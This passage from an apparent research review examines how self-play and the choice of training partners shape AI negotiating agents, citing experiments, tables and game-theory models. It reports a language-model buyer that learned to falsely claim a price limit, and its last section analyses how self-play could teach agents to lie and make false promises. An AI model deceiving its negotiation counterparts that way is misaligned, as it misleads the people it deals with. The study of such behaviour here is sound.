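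It is hard to check this rule directly for a neural network, so Rational Policy Gradient enforces it through training:

1. Each adversary gets a training partner of its own, which Lauffer and colleagues call a manipulator.
2. The adversary learns only to score well with that partner.
3. The partner changes its own play so that whatever the adversary learns will work badly with the main agent. To do this, it calculates how its behaviour will affect the adversary's next learning step.
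4. The researchers discard the partner when training ends.

In the example, the partner attacks in the south, and the adversary learns to do the same. The adversary then fails with a main agent that attacks in the north.

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked. An older method, adversarial diversity, rewards a set of agents for scoring well with their copies and badly with one another. In one small kitchen, its agents scored 240 with their copies and 1.25 with one another. They scored badly because they stood in front of the plates when paired with unfamiliar partners, not because they had learned incompatible ways of cooking. With the rationality requirement added, the agents scored 240 both with their copies and with one another, so that kitchen may never have required much of a convention.

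But a self-play agent could still fail in the same kitchen. One agent scored 240 with copies of itself, but its strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other. Rational Policy Gradient found a partner that moved anticlockwise, and the pair scored 4.6. In two more complicated kitchens, agents trained with this method worked much better with separately trained partners than self-play agents did.

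In one game, two players score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. A self-play agent scored 0.98 in training but only 0.16 against one kind of rational adversary. An agent that had trained against such adversaries scored slightly lower with familiar partners, at 0.93, but still scored 0.84 against difficult ones.

None of these tasks is a negotiation, and most are fully cooperative. The diversity version of the method took about three times as long to train as adversarial diversity, which took about twice as long as self-play. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the trained adversaries end up rational.

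The rule also permits more behavior than it seems to in games with several moves. A responder who refuses any offer below 4 is playing a best response to a proposer who never offers less, because the responder never has to carry out the threat. This is useful because some real responders behave this way. But for the same reason, the rule permits a partner who ruins the deal after a move that its own training partner never makes.

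### Opponents with different goals

In negotiation, opponents differ in what they want as well as in how they play. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) blame the stubbornness of Lewis and colleagues' agent on the goals of its training partner. The partner learned by imitating the human dialogues in Deal or No Deal, about 80 per cent of which ended in agreement, so it learned to agree to almost anything. In one dialogue, it accepted a deal worth nothing to it. An agent training against this partner has no reason to learn to compromise.

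Chawla and colleagues trained six agents, combining two rewards with three partners. The selfish reward is the agent's own score, xᵢ. The fair reward, adapted from an economic model of human bargaining, is

xᵢ − 0.75 · |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where xⱼ is the other player's score. A fair agent values a deal that pays it 9 points and its partner 3 at 4.5, so it prefers a deal that pays them 5 each. The partner was the imitator, or a selfish or fair agent that had already trained against the imitator. A dialogue that reached 20 messages without a deal scored zero for both sides, so a stubborn partner could teach the agent what happens when talks fail.

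Each agent then negotiated with nearly 100 people:

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

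Training with a selfish partner halved the selfish agent's rate of failed talks. The people it negotiated with gained about 1.5 points, but its own score did not change significantly. It reached more deals but took less from each one, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

This is good evidence that the choice of partner matters, but weaker evidence that variety does, because the improved agent also trained against only one kind of partner, though a more useful kind. Chawla and colleagues suggest that training against a range of personalities would be best for an agent that cares only about its own score. They tried this, but training became unstable. They think conversations in Deal or No Deal may be too short for an agent to work out its partner's personality.

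In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) trained an agent against several types of opponent. Their agents negotiated over which of six clauses to include in a contract, and each agent privately valued some clauses and disliked others. Selfish agents received their own points, while prosocial agents received theirs only if the deal benefited both sides and neither could do better without hurting the other. Two selfish agents that had trained together agreed in 88 per cent of negotiations, but the rate fell to 59 per cent when one of them met a selfish agent that had trained with a prosocial partner.

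The researchers then trained a selector that chose, on each turn, which of four agents' offers to make. It trained against all four agents in random order and reached agreement with each at least 86 per cent of the time. That supports training with variety, but the selector started with selfish offers and became more generous as time ran out whichever agent it faced, so it had not learned to recognise its opponents.

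Sunder and colleagues point out that an opponent's type is hard to judge until after a few moves. The selector's reward may also have mattered. It was the sum of both players' points, so the selector had little reason to claim more for itself against generous opponents. With people, the selector's own score was 0.57 of the maximum, no better than the four fixed agents' scores of 0.57 to 0.61.

### Competing for the same customer

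Negotiators also face competition from players outside the negotiation. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects trained agents in a simulated freight market, where shippers want low prices and carriers want high ones. Every shipper negotiates with every carrier at the same time, and each side gets up to six turns. A matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers, prioritizing the cheapest deals on the shippers' side and the most expensive on the carriers' side. A carrier can therefore agree on a price with a shipper and still lose that shipper to a rival.

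The researchers built nine negotiating programs and ran all of them on both sides of the market:

- Two followed fixed rules for making concessions.
- One sampled guesses about the opponent's limit and searched for a good offer.
- Two calculated the offer with the highest expected value.
- Two imitated the offers of one of those optimisers.
- Two learned by trial and error.

In the balanced market, all nine programs played on each side in 400 rounds of negotiation. The scarce markets ran for 432 rounds each, and the researchers removed two programs from one side, rotating through all 36 possible pairs.

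The two trial-and-error programs used the same learning algorithm but trained in different settings. The isolated learner negotiated with one opponent at a time, drawn from the five rule-based, search and optimising programs, and its reward depended on the agreed price. The competitive learner trained alongside one or two rivals for the same customer and received the price reward only if it won the match.

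The results for carriers show the share of rounds in which each program won a customer, followed by its average margin in dollars. A round without a customer counts as zero.

| Carrier program | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated learner | 62%, 90.4 | 84%, 142.0 | 16%, 40.8 |
| Competitive learner | 92%, 28.7 | 93%, 35.5 | 92%, 36.4 |
| Better of the two imitators | 79%, 98.5 | 84%, 111.9 | 62%, 65.1 |
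| Simpler optimiser | 79%, 79.8 | 87%, 78.7 | 76%, 75.4 |
| Simpler rule-based program | 93%, −45.8 | 93%, −18.5 | 94%, −62.1 |

The isolated learner earned more than all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when customers were scarce, its match rate fell to 16 per cent. It had trained against five types of opponent, but never against a rival who could take its customer by asking for less. The match rate of the search program, which also took no account of rivals, fell from 69 to 23 per cent.

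The competitive learner kept its match rate above 91 per cent as a carrier, and between 81 and 84 per cent as a shipper. This doesn't prove that training against rivals made it stable, because the rule-based programs were just as stable without training. The competitive learner also kept winning customers at poor prices. Even when customers were scarce, the isolated learner's average margin was slightly higher, because it made about $250 per match, compared with about $40 for the competitive learner. As a shipper, the competitive learner earned significantly less than all eight rivals in two of the three markets. In the balanced market, it averaged $788, while the others averaged between $1,039 and $1,125.

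De Avila-Armenta and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between training and use. One of the program's inputs describes how its other negotiations are going. In training, the program had only one negotiation at a time, so this input stayed at a neutral value. In the tournament, it had several at once, but the researchers kept the input at neutral because the program had never learned to use any other value. It therefore couldn't hold out for a better price when its other talks were going well. In one round they examined, it opened as a shipper with an offer at about 94 per cent of the most it could pay, and the carriers accepted at once.

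They haven't retrained the program with a working input, so this explanation remains untested. The reward used in training may also be a cause. A deal earned between 0 and 1 depending on its price, but the competitive learner lost 0.5 if talks failed and 0.15 if it lost the customer to a rival. The isolated learner received zero when talks failed. An even chance of a deal worth 0.8 or no deal is worth 0.4 on average to the isolated learner but only 0.15 to the competitive learner, so only the isolated learner should prefer it to a certain deal worth 0.3. In the tournament, a failed negotiation carried no penalty. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues reject the idea that the reward ignored price, but they don't consider whether these penalties made the program settle too readily.

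They also entered nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters in smaller markets, with instructions but no training for the task. In 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs, the models earned significantly less in 32 and significantly more in none. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest average profit of any shipper, although its lead could have been due to chance. The largest DeepSeek model won a customer only 2.5 per cent of the time because it usually exceeded the 90-second limit on the researchers' workstation. All nine are well behind the best models of 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

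All four authors work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight-brokering and negotiation software, and they disclose this as a potential competing interest. They have published their code and logs. The prices were synthetic, nobody tuned the programs for each market, and no people took part, so the dollar amounts are not a guide to real freight markets. The collapse of the isolated learner is more informative because it shows that a designer can vary the opponents and still leave out the kind of competition that matters.

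### When self-play does as well

In *Training a Negotiating Agent through Self-Play*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Jurševskis (2022) found no clear advantage in training against a range of opponents, as there should be if variety were essential. He trained one agent against a fixed set of opponents and another by self-play against a single learning opponent, then tested both against ten unfamiliar agents that students had built for a course. On a scale from 0 to 1, the self-play agent averaged 0.704 and the other averaged 0.671, but the results varied enough between repetitions that this is best read as a tie.

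The two agents earned their scores in different ways. The self-play agent reached a deal in 81.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 98.8 per cent for the other agent. Its opponents averaged 0.242, while the other agent's opponents averaged 0.764. A failed negotiation scored zero, so the self-play agent must have earned roughly 0.87 per deal, compared with 0.68 for the other. It had learned to hold out, and the student-built agents gave in often enough for this to work, but people might not, as happened with Lewis and colleagues' agent.

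Self-play in this experiment could also expose the agent to different strategies, because Jurševskis used an opponent that had the same design as the agent but learned separately. When he trained the agent against two such opponents, its average rose to 0.743, slightly above the 0.734 it reached with a mixture of self-play and the fixed set. With five, it fell to 0.691. He suggests that the drop came from updating each opponent more often, on less experience. A little variety may have helped, but adding more opponents did not reliably improve the agent, and a fixed set of designed opponents was no better than opponents that learned alongside it.

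### Opponents nobody thought to include

A designer can include only the types of opponent they think of or can generate, and human data may not supply the missing ones. *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (2021) notes that standard negotiation datasets come from anonymous people who meet only once, so they leave out much of how people bargain when they know each other or expect to meet again. An agent that practises against an imitator trained on such data won't learn how to deal with grudges or favours.

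The harm from leaving a type of opponent out of training depends on how common that type is. Suppose a fifth of real opponents are of a type the agent never met in training, and the rest appear in the same proportions as in training. If no negotiation can score below zero, then even an agent that scores zero against every unfamiliar opponent keeps four fifths of its average training score. That loss is tolerable for an agent that can't predict every opponent it will meet.

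This calculation assumes that the mix of opponents stays the same once the agent is in use. But if a bargaining strategy works well against the agent, other players have a reason to adopt it. A type of opponent that was too rare to include in training could then become the one the agent meets most often.

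## Does self-play teach an agent to exploit weaker or different reasoners?

An agent could in principle profit from other players' weaknesses. It would have to notice a regular mistake, find a response that exploits it, and judge whether the gain is worth the risk. Self-play may not teach this, mainly because the agent trains against copies of itself, which correct their mistakes as it learns to punish them.

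### The missing training signal

Suppose two copies of an agent bargain over a price, and the buyer sometimes reveals its budget in its first message. A seller that notices can charge the whole budget and gain 4 extra points. Early in self-play, the buyer reveals its budget in half the games, so noticing is worth an average of 2 points per game. The seller learns to notice, but the buyer also learns to keep its budget hidden, because revealing it leads to bad scores. Once the buyer reveals its budget in only one game in 1,000, noticing is worth an average of 0.004 points per game, too little to stand out from the random variation in scores.

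The agent may still have the skill, but later training doesn't maintain it, and other changes to its network can erase it. A person who negotiates with the finished agent may still reveal their budget or make a mistake that no copy of the agent ever made.

If a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock 50 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 25 per cent each, an agent that chooses evenly among the three moves earns 0 points on average. An agent that always plays paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, so it earns an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per round, which the first agent misses. But if the opponent switches to playing only scissors, the agent that always plays paper loses a point every round.

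When all the copies have settled on the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, every strategy earns 0 on average against them. An agent that counts its opponent's moves and switches to paper when it sees too much rock then scores the same as an agent that counts nothing, so training does not favor counting.

Regret matching could exploit this opponent if it kept running during the match. While it played the even mixture, its regret for not playing paper would grow by 0.25 points per round, and it would soon play paper almost every time. But a self-play agent usually stops learning when training ends, and it keeps the strategy it learned against copies of itself that had no such bias.

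### Shallow and deep reasoners

Opponents also differ in how many steps they think ahead. In a guessing game that economists use to study this, each of many players names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who choose at random average 50, so the best response to them is 33.3. The best response to a group that guesses 33.3 is 22.2. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0, because if everyone guessed a higher number, each player would have a reason to go lower.

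Self-play takes the same steps. If the copies start with an average guess of 50 and each round of training moves them to the best response to the previous round, their guess falls by a third each round and is below 1 after ten rounds.

Suppose the finished agent, which guesses 0, plays with nine people. Four of them guess 50, four guess 33.3 and one guesses 22.2. The average of all ten guesses is 35.6 and two-thirds of that is 23.7, so the person who guessed 22.2 wins. The agent would have guessed 22.2 after its second round of training, but it kept lowering its guess because its copies did.

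With only two players, the lower guess always wins. For example, if one player guesses 0 and the other guesses 50, the target (two-thirds of the average) is 16.7, which is closer to 0. The equilibrium guess of 0 therefore can't lose to any opponent, as expected in a two-player zero-sum game, but it can lose when there are three or more players.

This way of classifying players is known as the level-k model. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, trace it to economists' work in the 1990s, including Nagel's experiments with guessing games, and write it as

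a⁽ᵏ⁾ = BR(a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)

where a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the action of a level-k player and BR means the best response. A level-0 player does not reason about the others at all, so the researcher has to specify what it does. In the guessing game, a level-0 player guesses 50 on average, a level-1 player 33.3 and a level-2 player 22.2.

In the cognitive-hierarchy models that Camerer, Ho and Chong set out in 2004, a player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels, rather than all exactly one level below. A level-2 player who thinks half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of 41.7 and guesses 27.8.

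An agent has to think exactly one step further than other players to exploit them in this game. That requires knowing their level, which a negotiator's offers may not reveal. Zhang and Sarkar give an example from a game of dividing items, in which every player values every item. Suppose a level-0 player asks for two hats. A level-1 player expects this and claims everything else. A level-2 player expects that claim, so it also asks for the two hats, but for a different reason than the level-0 player.

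### What an equilibrium strategy still gains

An equilibrium strategy can profit from many of an opponent's mistakes without detecting them. Pluribus won money from poker professionals and DORA beat leading players at two-player Diplomacy, both without adapting to individual opponents.

Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, surrender, that lost a point to each of the other three. An agent playing rock, paper and scissors equally often would gain a point every time its opponent surrendered. This strategy profits from a move that is bad in itself, but not from reasonable moves played in the wrong proportions, such as too much rock. How much potential profit an equilibrium agent misses therefore depends on which mistakes its opponents make.

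Early in self-play, the agent plays against weak copies of itself, so it gets some practice against crude mistakes. If it also trains against its past selves and has a memory, it can learn to tell weaker versions from stronger ones. But its early versions may not make the mistakes people make. Training against past selves gave Anthony and colleagues' agent no advantage among human-like opponents.

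An agent can also use safe exploitation, which means starting from an equilibrium strategy and departing from it only when the possible loss is limited. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, no departure is completely safe, because an opponent can play rock without losing anything on average, wait for the agent to favor paper, and then switch to scissors. The agent can still cap its loss, for example by returning to the even mixture for good once it has lost 10 points playing paper. With the surrender move, it can avoid even that risk. Each time the opponent surrenders, the agent gains a point more than the equilibrium guarantees, and it can risk that point by playing paper for one round. If it loses the round, it still has what the equilibrium guarantees.

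Other methods accept some losses at first in return for a long-run guarantee. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, smooth fictitious play. It adds a little random noise to the agent's estimates of what each response would earn, so that the opponent can't predict what the agent will do. As with regret matching, the agent's expected average regret shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does.

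In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret provides both safety and exploitation. Some fixed strategy would always have earned at least the equilibrium payoff, so an agent with low regret can't end up far below it. Against the opponent who plays rock half the time, the best fixed strategy earns 0.25, and the agent's average payoff approaches that after early losses while it is still learning.

The guarantee means less in negotiation. Regret is calculated as if the opponent's past moves were fixed, but the opponent might have responded differently to tougher offers, perhaps by refusing to deal with the agent again. An agent can therefore have low regret even when different behavior would have led to a much better relationship with the opponent.

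### Training against a fixed opponent

If self-play fails to teach exploitation because the copies keep changing, an agent should learn to exploit an opponent that stays the same. Results from Bakhtin and colleagues, who used two methods to train agents to beat DORA at two-player Diplomacy, support this. In the simpler method, the agent learned by trial and error, without access to DORA's networks, and won 77.0 per cent of its games. The other agent started as a copy of DORA and continued training against a fixed DORA, with a change that made it learn a best response instead of an equilibrium. It won 90.5 per cent.

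The second exploiter began with everything DORA had learned from self-play, which was enough to win half its games. It improved on that through further training against a fixed target. When Bakhtin and colleagues let it re-estimate the value of positions but not learn new orders, it won only 65.7 per cent. To do better, it had to find orders that DORA would not have proposed. They point out that exploiting a fixed agent is easier than becoming hard to exploit, because an exploiter doesn't need to balance its moves to stay unpredictable.

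Part of the 90.5 per cent may reflect better play in general. Bakhtin and colleagues note that in Go, some superhuman programs beat other superhuman programs nearly every time without training aimed at them. The exploiters also needed long training to find DORA's weaknesses. Leagues with exploiters use such training to strengthen the main agents, but a negotiator rarely gets thousands of practice games against the same person.

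#### A buyer trained against one seller

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to haggle over prices as a buyer. The buyer and seller both started as the same 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, but training changed only the buyer's weights, so this was not self-play. The software blocked any sale below the seller's cost.

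The buyer knew its own budget, B, and the seller knew its own cost, C. If they agreed on a price P, the buyer's reward was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

limited to between −1 and 1. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 earns 0.75. A price of $30 earns the full point, and a price of $50 earns nothing. If the cost is above the budget, any deal costs the buyer a full point, so it should walk away for a reward of 0. Offering more than the budget ended the talks with a reward of −1.

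The buyer trained on 802 products from Amazon price data, and its behaviour changed in four phases:

1. It began by opening close to its budget. Over the first 12 training steps, it learned to open much lower.
2. From steps 12 to 20, it opened so low that the seller often walked away. Talks grew longer and the share that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point.
3. From steps 20 to 30, it raised its opening offers slightly and reached more deals.
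4. From steps 30 to 60, it lowered its opening offers again, but about 90 per cent of talks now ended in a deal.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. For one product, with a buyer's budget of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and falsely claimed it could go no higher. The seller accepted $30. The longer conversations fit their explanation, but the buyer might also have learned how many refusals this seller would tolerate.

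To find out how much carried over, they tested the buyer on 128 new products and against sellers it had not met. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model set to a high level of reasoning, was both a rival buyer and one of the new sellers. In other tests, the instructions told the seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly every offer. The average rewards were as follows:

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | GPT-5.4 seller | Begging seller | Insulting seller | Unyielding seller |
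|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.766 | 0.408 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| Untrained Qwen3 | 0.013 | −0.274 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 0.182 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |

The trained buyer's reward nearly halved when GPT-5.4 was the seller, but so did the GPT-5.4 buyer's. Most of the drop is therefore probably due to a tougher seller, and the trained buyer had learned more than the quirks of its training partner. However, its deal rate fell from 92 to 75 per cent, while the GPT-5.4 buyer's stayed at about 91 per cent.

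The exact size of the trained buyer's lead is uncertain. The published results also give its share of the available gain in completed deals with the GPT-5.4 seller as 0.408. Since a quarter of the talks earned nothing, its average reward should then have been about 0.31. The same correction would lower the GPT-5.4 buyer's reward to about 0.17, so the trained buyer would still be well ahead.

These results support training against an opponent that can be exploited. If the seller had also been learning, it could have started to refuse opening offers of $10, and the buyer might have learned to bargain quite differently. However, no people took part. Lewis and colleagues' agent also learned to hold out by training against a frozen partner, and many people walked away from it. The buyer's deal rate fell against a stronger seller, which suggests that people could walk away from this agent too.

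### Adapting during a series of negotiations

An agent that can't train against its opponent in advance can still study it as they play. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that it has to, because no single policy is best against every opponent. They prove this for two bargaining games, but the proof allows for very strange opponents, such as one that makes a deal only after hearing one particular sentence. In a more informative experiment, they gave language models seven different sets of instructions, such as to be cunning, to value fairness or to respond in kind, and no set did best against all the others.

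Language models did not adapt well just because they could see what had happened before. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, bargained over a price 20 times, the first player usually did about as well in the last five rounds as in the first five. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore added a procedure based on fictitious play, which leaves the model's weights unchanged:

1. A second language model reads the record of earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part.
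2. The agent drafts five different strategies and a message for each.
3. For each message, the program simulates the rest of the negotiation against the imitated opponent.
4. The agent sends the message that led to the best result.

When the second model can't predict the opponent's response with confidence, its instructions are to guess in the agent's favour. This encourages the agent to try offers whose outcomes are still uncertain.

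The simulation's accuracy depends on how closely it imitates the opponent. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the error in a predicted score is at most the sum of the imitation's errors at each of the opponent's turns. If the imitation's probabilities are off by up to 0.02 on each of five turns, the predicted score is off by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A best response to a poor model can still go badly wrong, as BRBot did when it relied on mistakes that people rarely make.

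Further tests of the procedure covered three other model families and two games, each played from both sides. The procedure improved on the plain model in all 12 comparisons and beat every alternative method in 11, although some of the leads were well within the margin of error. Giving the models more time to think, without the simulation, lowered their scores in four of the eight comparisons where this was possible. The agent faced only language models and met the same opponent repeatedly, so the method still needs testing with people and in one-off negotiations.

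This procedure could be combined with self-play, with self-play supplying a strong starting policy and the simulation adjusting it to the opponent. The agent could then exploit the opponent even though self-play had not taught it to.

### Opponents of known depth

Two studies from August 2026 directly tested whether language models adjust to opponents who reason more or less deeply. Neither study used self-play to train its models for the task, so their results show what self-play training would have to add.

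Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had language models and people play 40-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. The people thought they were playing another person. The models saw letters instead of the names of the moves, so that they couldn't rely on familiar habits.

The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek's chat model at every level of reasoning depth in the opponent. With each extra level, GPT-5's average score rose by 0.057 points per round, while people's fell by 0.032 and DeepSeek's by 0.233. GPT-5 may have improved because a program that reasons deeply by a fixed rule is still predictable to a player who works out the rule.

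In a statistical model of the players' choices, GPT-5 usually appeared to reason one level above its opponent, while people and DeepSeek appeared to do so only against opponents who reasoned shallowly. But players whose choices more often matched one level above their opponent's did not score significantly higher, so GPT-5 may have won partly by other means.

In a second game, the player was an employee who could work or shirk, and a program playing the employer decided whether to inspect, adapting to the employee's habits. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, worked in fewer than 5 per cent of rounds and averaged 0.37 points. When Sohail and colleagues asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it varied its behaviour far more and averaged 0.56, about the same as people. Changing only the instructions brought out a skill the model had not been using.

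Zhang and Sarkar tested deeper reasoning by pitting four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, against opponents from level 0 to level 9. They used four games designed so that each level called for a different action. When told how deeply their opponent reasoned, three of the four models chose the exact best response between 71 and 93 per cent of the time, depending on the game. Sonnet did so only about half the time, and when it failed, it had usually stopped one level short.

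In another version of the test, the models had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. They still did well in one game. In the game closest to negotiation, where two players each demand a share of 20 points, no model chose the exact best response more than 3 per cent of the time, compared with 49 to 88 per cent when they knew the opponent's level. The score counted only exact matches, so it doesn't show how many points the models lost, but even answers within one level of the right one were rare.

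The models did especially badly against level-0 opponents. They often identified such an opponent's move correctly but then reasoned several steps too far when choosing their own, like the agent that guesses 0 among people who guess 50. Deep reasoning is of little use here unless the agent also stops at the right depth.

Larger models and general training do not clearly solve this problem. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that larger models reason more deeply. Training models to follow instructions raised the reasoning level they started at, but did not affect how they changed over later rounds.

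An agent that understands its opponent may not benefit from that understanding. In bargaining experiments, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that language models could mostly infer what the other side wanted but seldom used that knowledge to plan their concessions. Their results depended more on opening offers and turn-by-turn concessions. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), all 13 models captured slightly less of the available gain when they received useful clues about their counterpart, and the drop was statistically clear for nine of them. Smaller models had trouble acting even when they knew the counterpart's type.

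Self-play might help with this last problem, because it rewards the result of a whole negotiation rather than how sensible each message looks. But it still wouldn't reward the agent for adjusting to different types of opponent. To test this directly, researchers could pair an agent trained by self-play with opponents of known reasoning depth and measure how far it falls short of the best response to each.

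### Unequal negotiators in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when agents of unequal strength bargain for people. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, to trade their belongings through agents running its Claude models. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

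Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted for real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

In the mixed runs, the same people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 13 and 12 per cent of the average price, which was $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Items were also somewhat more likely to sell with Opus, but that difference could have been due to chance.

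The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. They rated their deals 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

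Project Deal shows that a stronger agent can get better prices, but not that it does so by exploiting the weaker one. Opus might instead describe items better or ask for more. Anthropic reports that Opus sellers averaged $24.18 when the buyer used Haiku and $18.63 when the buyer also used Opus. This gap is consistent with exploitation, but the items sold may have differed between the two cases. Anthropic also cautions that the agents chose whom to trade with, so Opus may have gained partly by finding better opportunities.

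A model's strength doesn't always determine who gains. In simulated supply-chain talks, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that the company that made a model was a more reliable predictor of which side would gain than the model's general capability. The degree of patience set in the agent's instructions mattered most, accounting for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Both findings may be right, since the studies tested different instructions in different markets.

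Whatever gave Opus its advantage, the people on the losing side had little reason to respond to it. Self-play removes a weakness because the copy that has it loses reward. A person who can't tell that their agent got a poor price gets no such signal, so the agent's weakness can last.

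## Does self-play teach deception and manipulation?

An agent might learn to mislead other players even if it never learns to notice their weaknesses. But a lie helps the speaker only if the listener believes it. In self-play, the listener is a copy of the speaker, and the listener loses points whenever it acts on a false message.

Suppose that before each turn, Italy can promise to support a French attack. If France attacks and the support arrives, France gains 3 points. If it attacks alone, it loses 2, and if it stays at home, it scores nothing. When Italy keeps a share q of its promises, a France that believes them earns an average of

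3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2

which is above zero only if Italy keeps more than 40 per cent of them. Suppose also that Italy always gains most by marching into the province that the French army has just left. Early in training, the copies playing Italy learn to promise support and then attack. Once they keep fewer than 40 per cent of their promises, the copies playing France do better by staying at home, and from then on lying earns Italy nothing.

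This doesn't make Italy honest, though. If France ignores the promise, Italy scores the same whether the promise is true, false or never made, so training doesn't discourage false promises. A person playing as France for the first time may well believe one.

### When cheap talk carries information

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff or bind the sender to anything. Messages in both Diplomacy and Deal or No Deal are cheap talk. How much a listener can learn from them depends on how far the two players' interests overlap.

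In a two-player zero-sum game, any message that helps the listener hurts the speaker, so the listener should ignore what the speaker says. Bakhtin and colleagues note that communication has no value in chess, Go or poker. When the players' interests coincide, for example when two allies only need to attack in the same direction, the listener can believe "I'm going north" because the speaker gains nothing by lying.

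In 1982, the economists Crawford and Sobel worked out what happens when two parties' interests only partly align. In an invented example of their model, a contractor knows how many weeks a job needs, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The client decides how many weeks to allow and wants to match that number exactly, but the contractor wants 10 weeks more. If the client believed every estimate, the contractor would add 10 weeks. The client would learn to subtract 10, the contractor would then add 20, and soon the client could no longer learn from the estimates how long the job needs.

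A vaguer message can still work. If the contractor says only "short" or "long", and "short" means anything below t weeks, the client allows t/2 weeks for a short job and (t + 100)/2 for a long one. A contractor whose job needs exactly t weeks wants t + b, where b is the extra time. For both messages to be equally attractive to this contractor, t + b must lie halfway between the two allowances, so

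t = 50 − 2b

With b = 10, the dividing line is at 30 weeks, and the client allows 15 weeks or 65. Neither side can do better by changing what it says or does. If b is 25 or more, there is no dividing line, and the client learns nothing from the contractor's messages.

Whatever the players' interests, there is also an equilibrium in which the speaker sends random messages and the listener ignores them. Agents that learn from scratch start close to this equilibrium, because their first messages are random and give the copy they play against no reason to listen. They may never learn to use messages, either truthfully or deceptively. A language model starts with words that already have meanings, which makes both truthful and deceptive use more likely.

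### How lies can survive between copies

Poker programs learn to bluff by self-play, so an agent can learn to mislead copies of itself. Suppose a player bets an amount equal to the pot. An opponent who calls wins twice that amount if the bet is a bluff and loses that amount if the player has the stronger hand, so calling breaks even when a third of such bets are bluffs. An opponent who knows this fraction still doesn't know which bets are bluffs.

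A failed bluff loses money, which limits how often bluffing is profitable. Sending a false message has no direct penalty, but partly shared interests can limit lying enough that players keep listening to each other. Suppose France gains 3 points by attacking with Italy's support and loses 2 if Italy betrays it. Italy does better by supporting the attack in 60 per cent of positions, and only Italy knows which ones. If Italy promises support every time, France still gains an average of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 point by attacking, so it keeps attacking, and Italy profits from the 40 per cent of promises that are false. France attacks because of the odds and learns nothing from the promise itself. But if France has come to treat silence as a sign that Italy will attack, Italy has to keep making false promises to hide its plans.

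The private item values in Deal or No Deal similarly make lying possible. A copy can't see whether its partner wants the books, and some partners do value them, so it can't rule out a false claim of interest. Language models also start self-play knowing a lot about how people persuade one another, so training only has to make familiar lies more frequent. The haggling buyer that learned to claim falsely that it could go no higher shows how readily this can happen, though it trained against a fixed seller rather than a copy of itself.

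The closest thing to a direct test suggests that self-play does not teach deception. After Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 by self-play, its messages contradicted the facts of the game or its earlier statements far less often. They were counting mistakes, not measuring deception, and they trained the model for only ten rounds. Still, a model that was learning to lie about what it values would probably have produced more of these contradictions.

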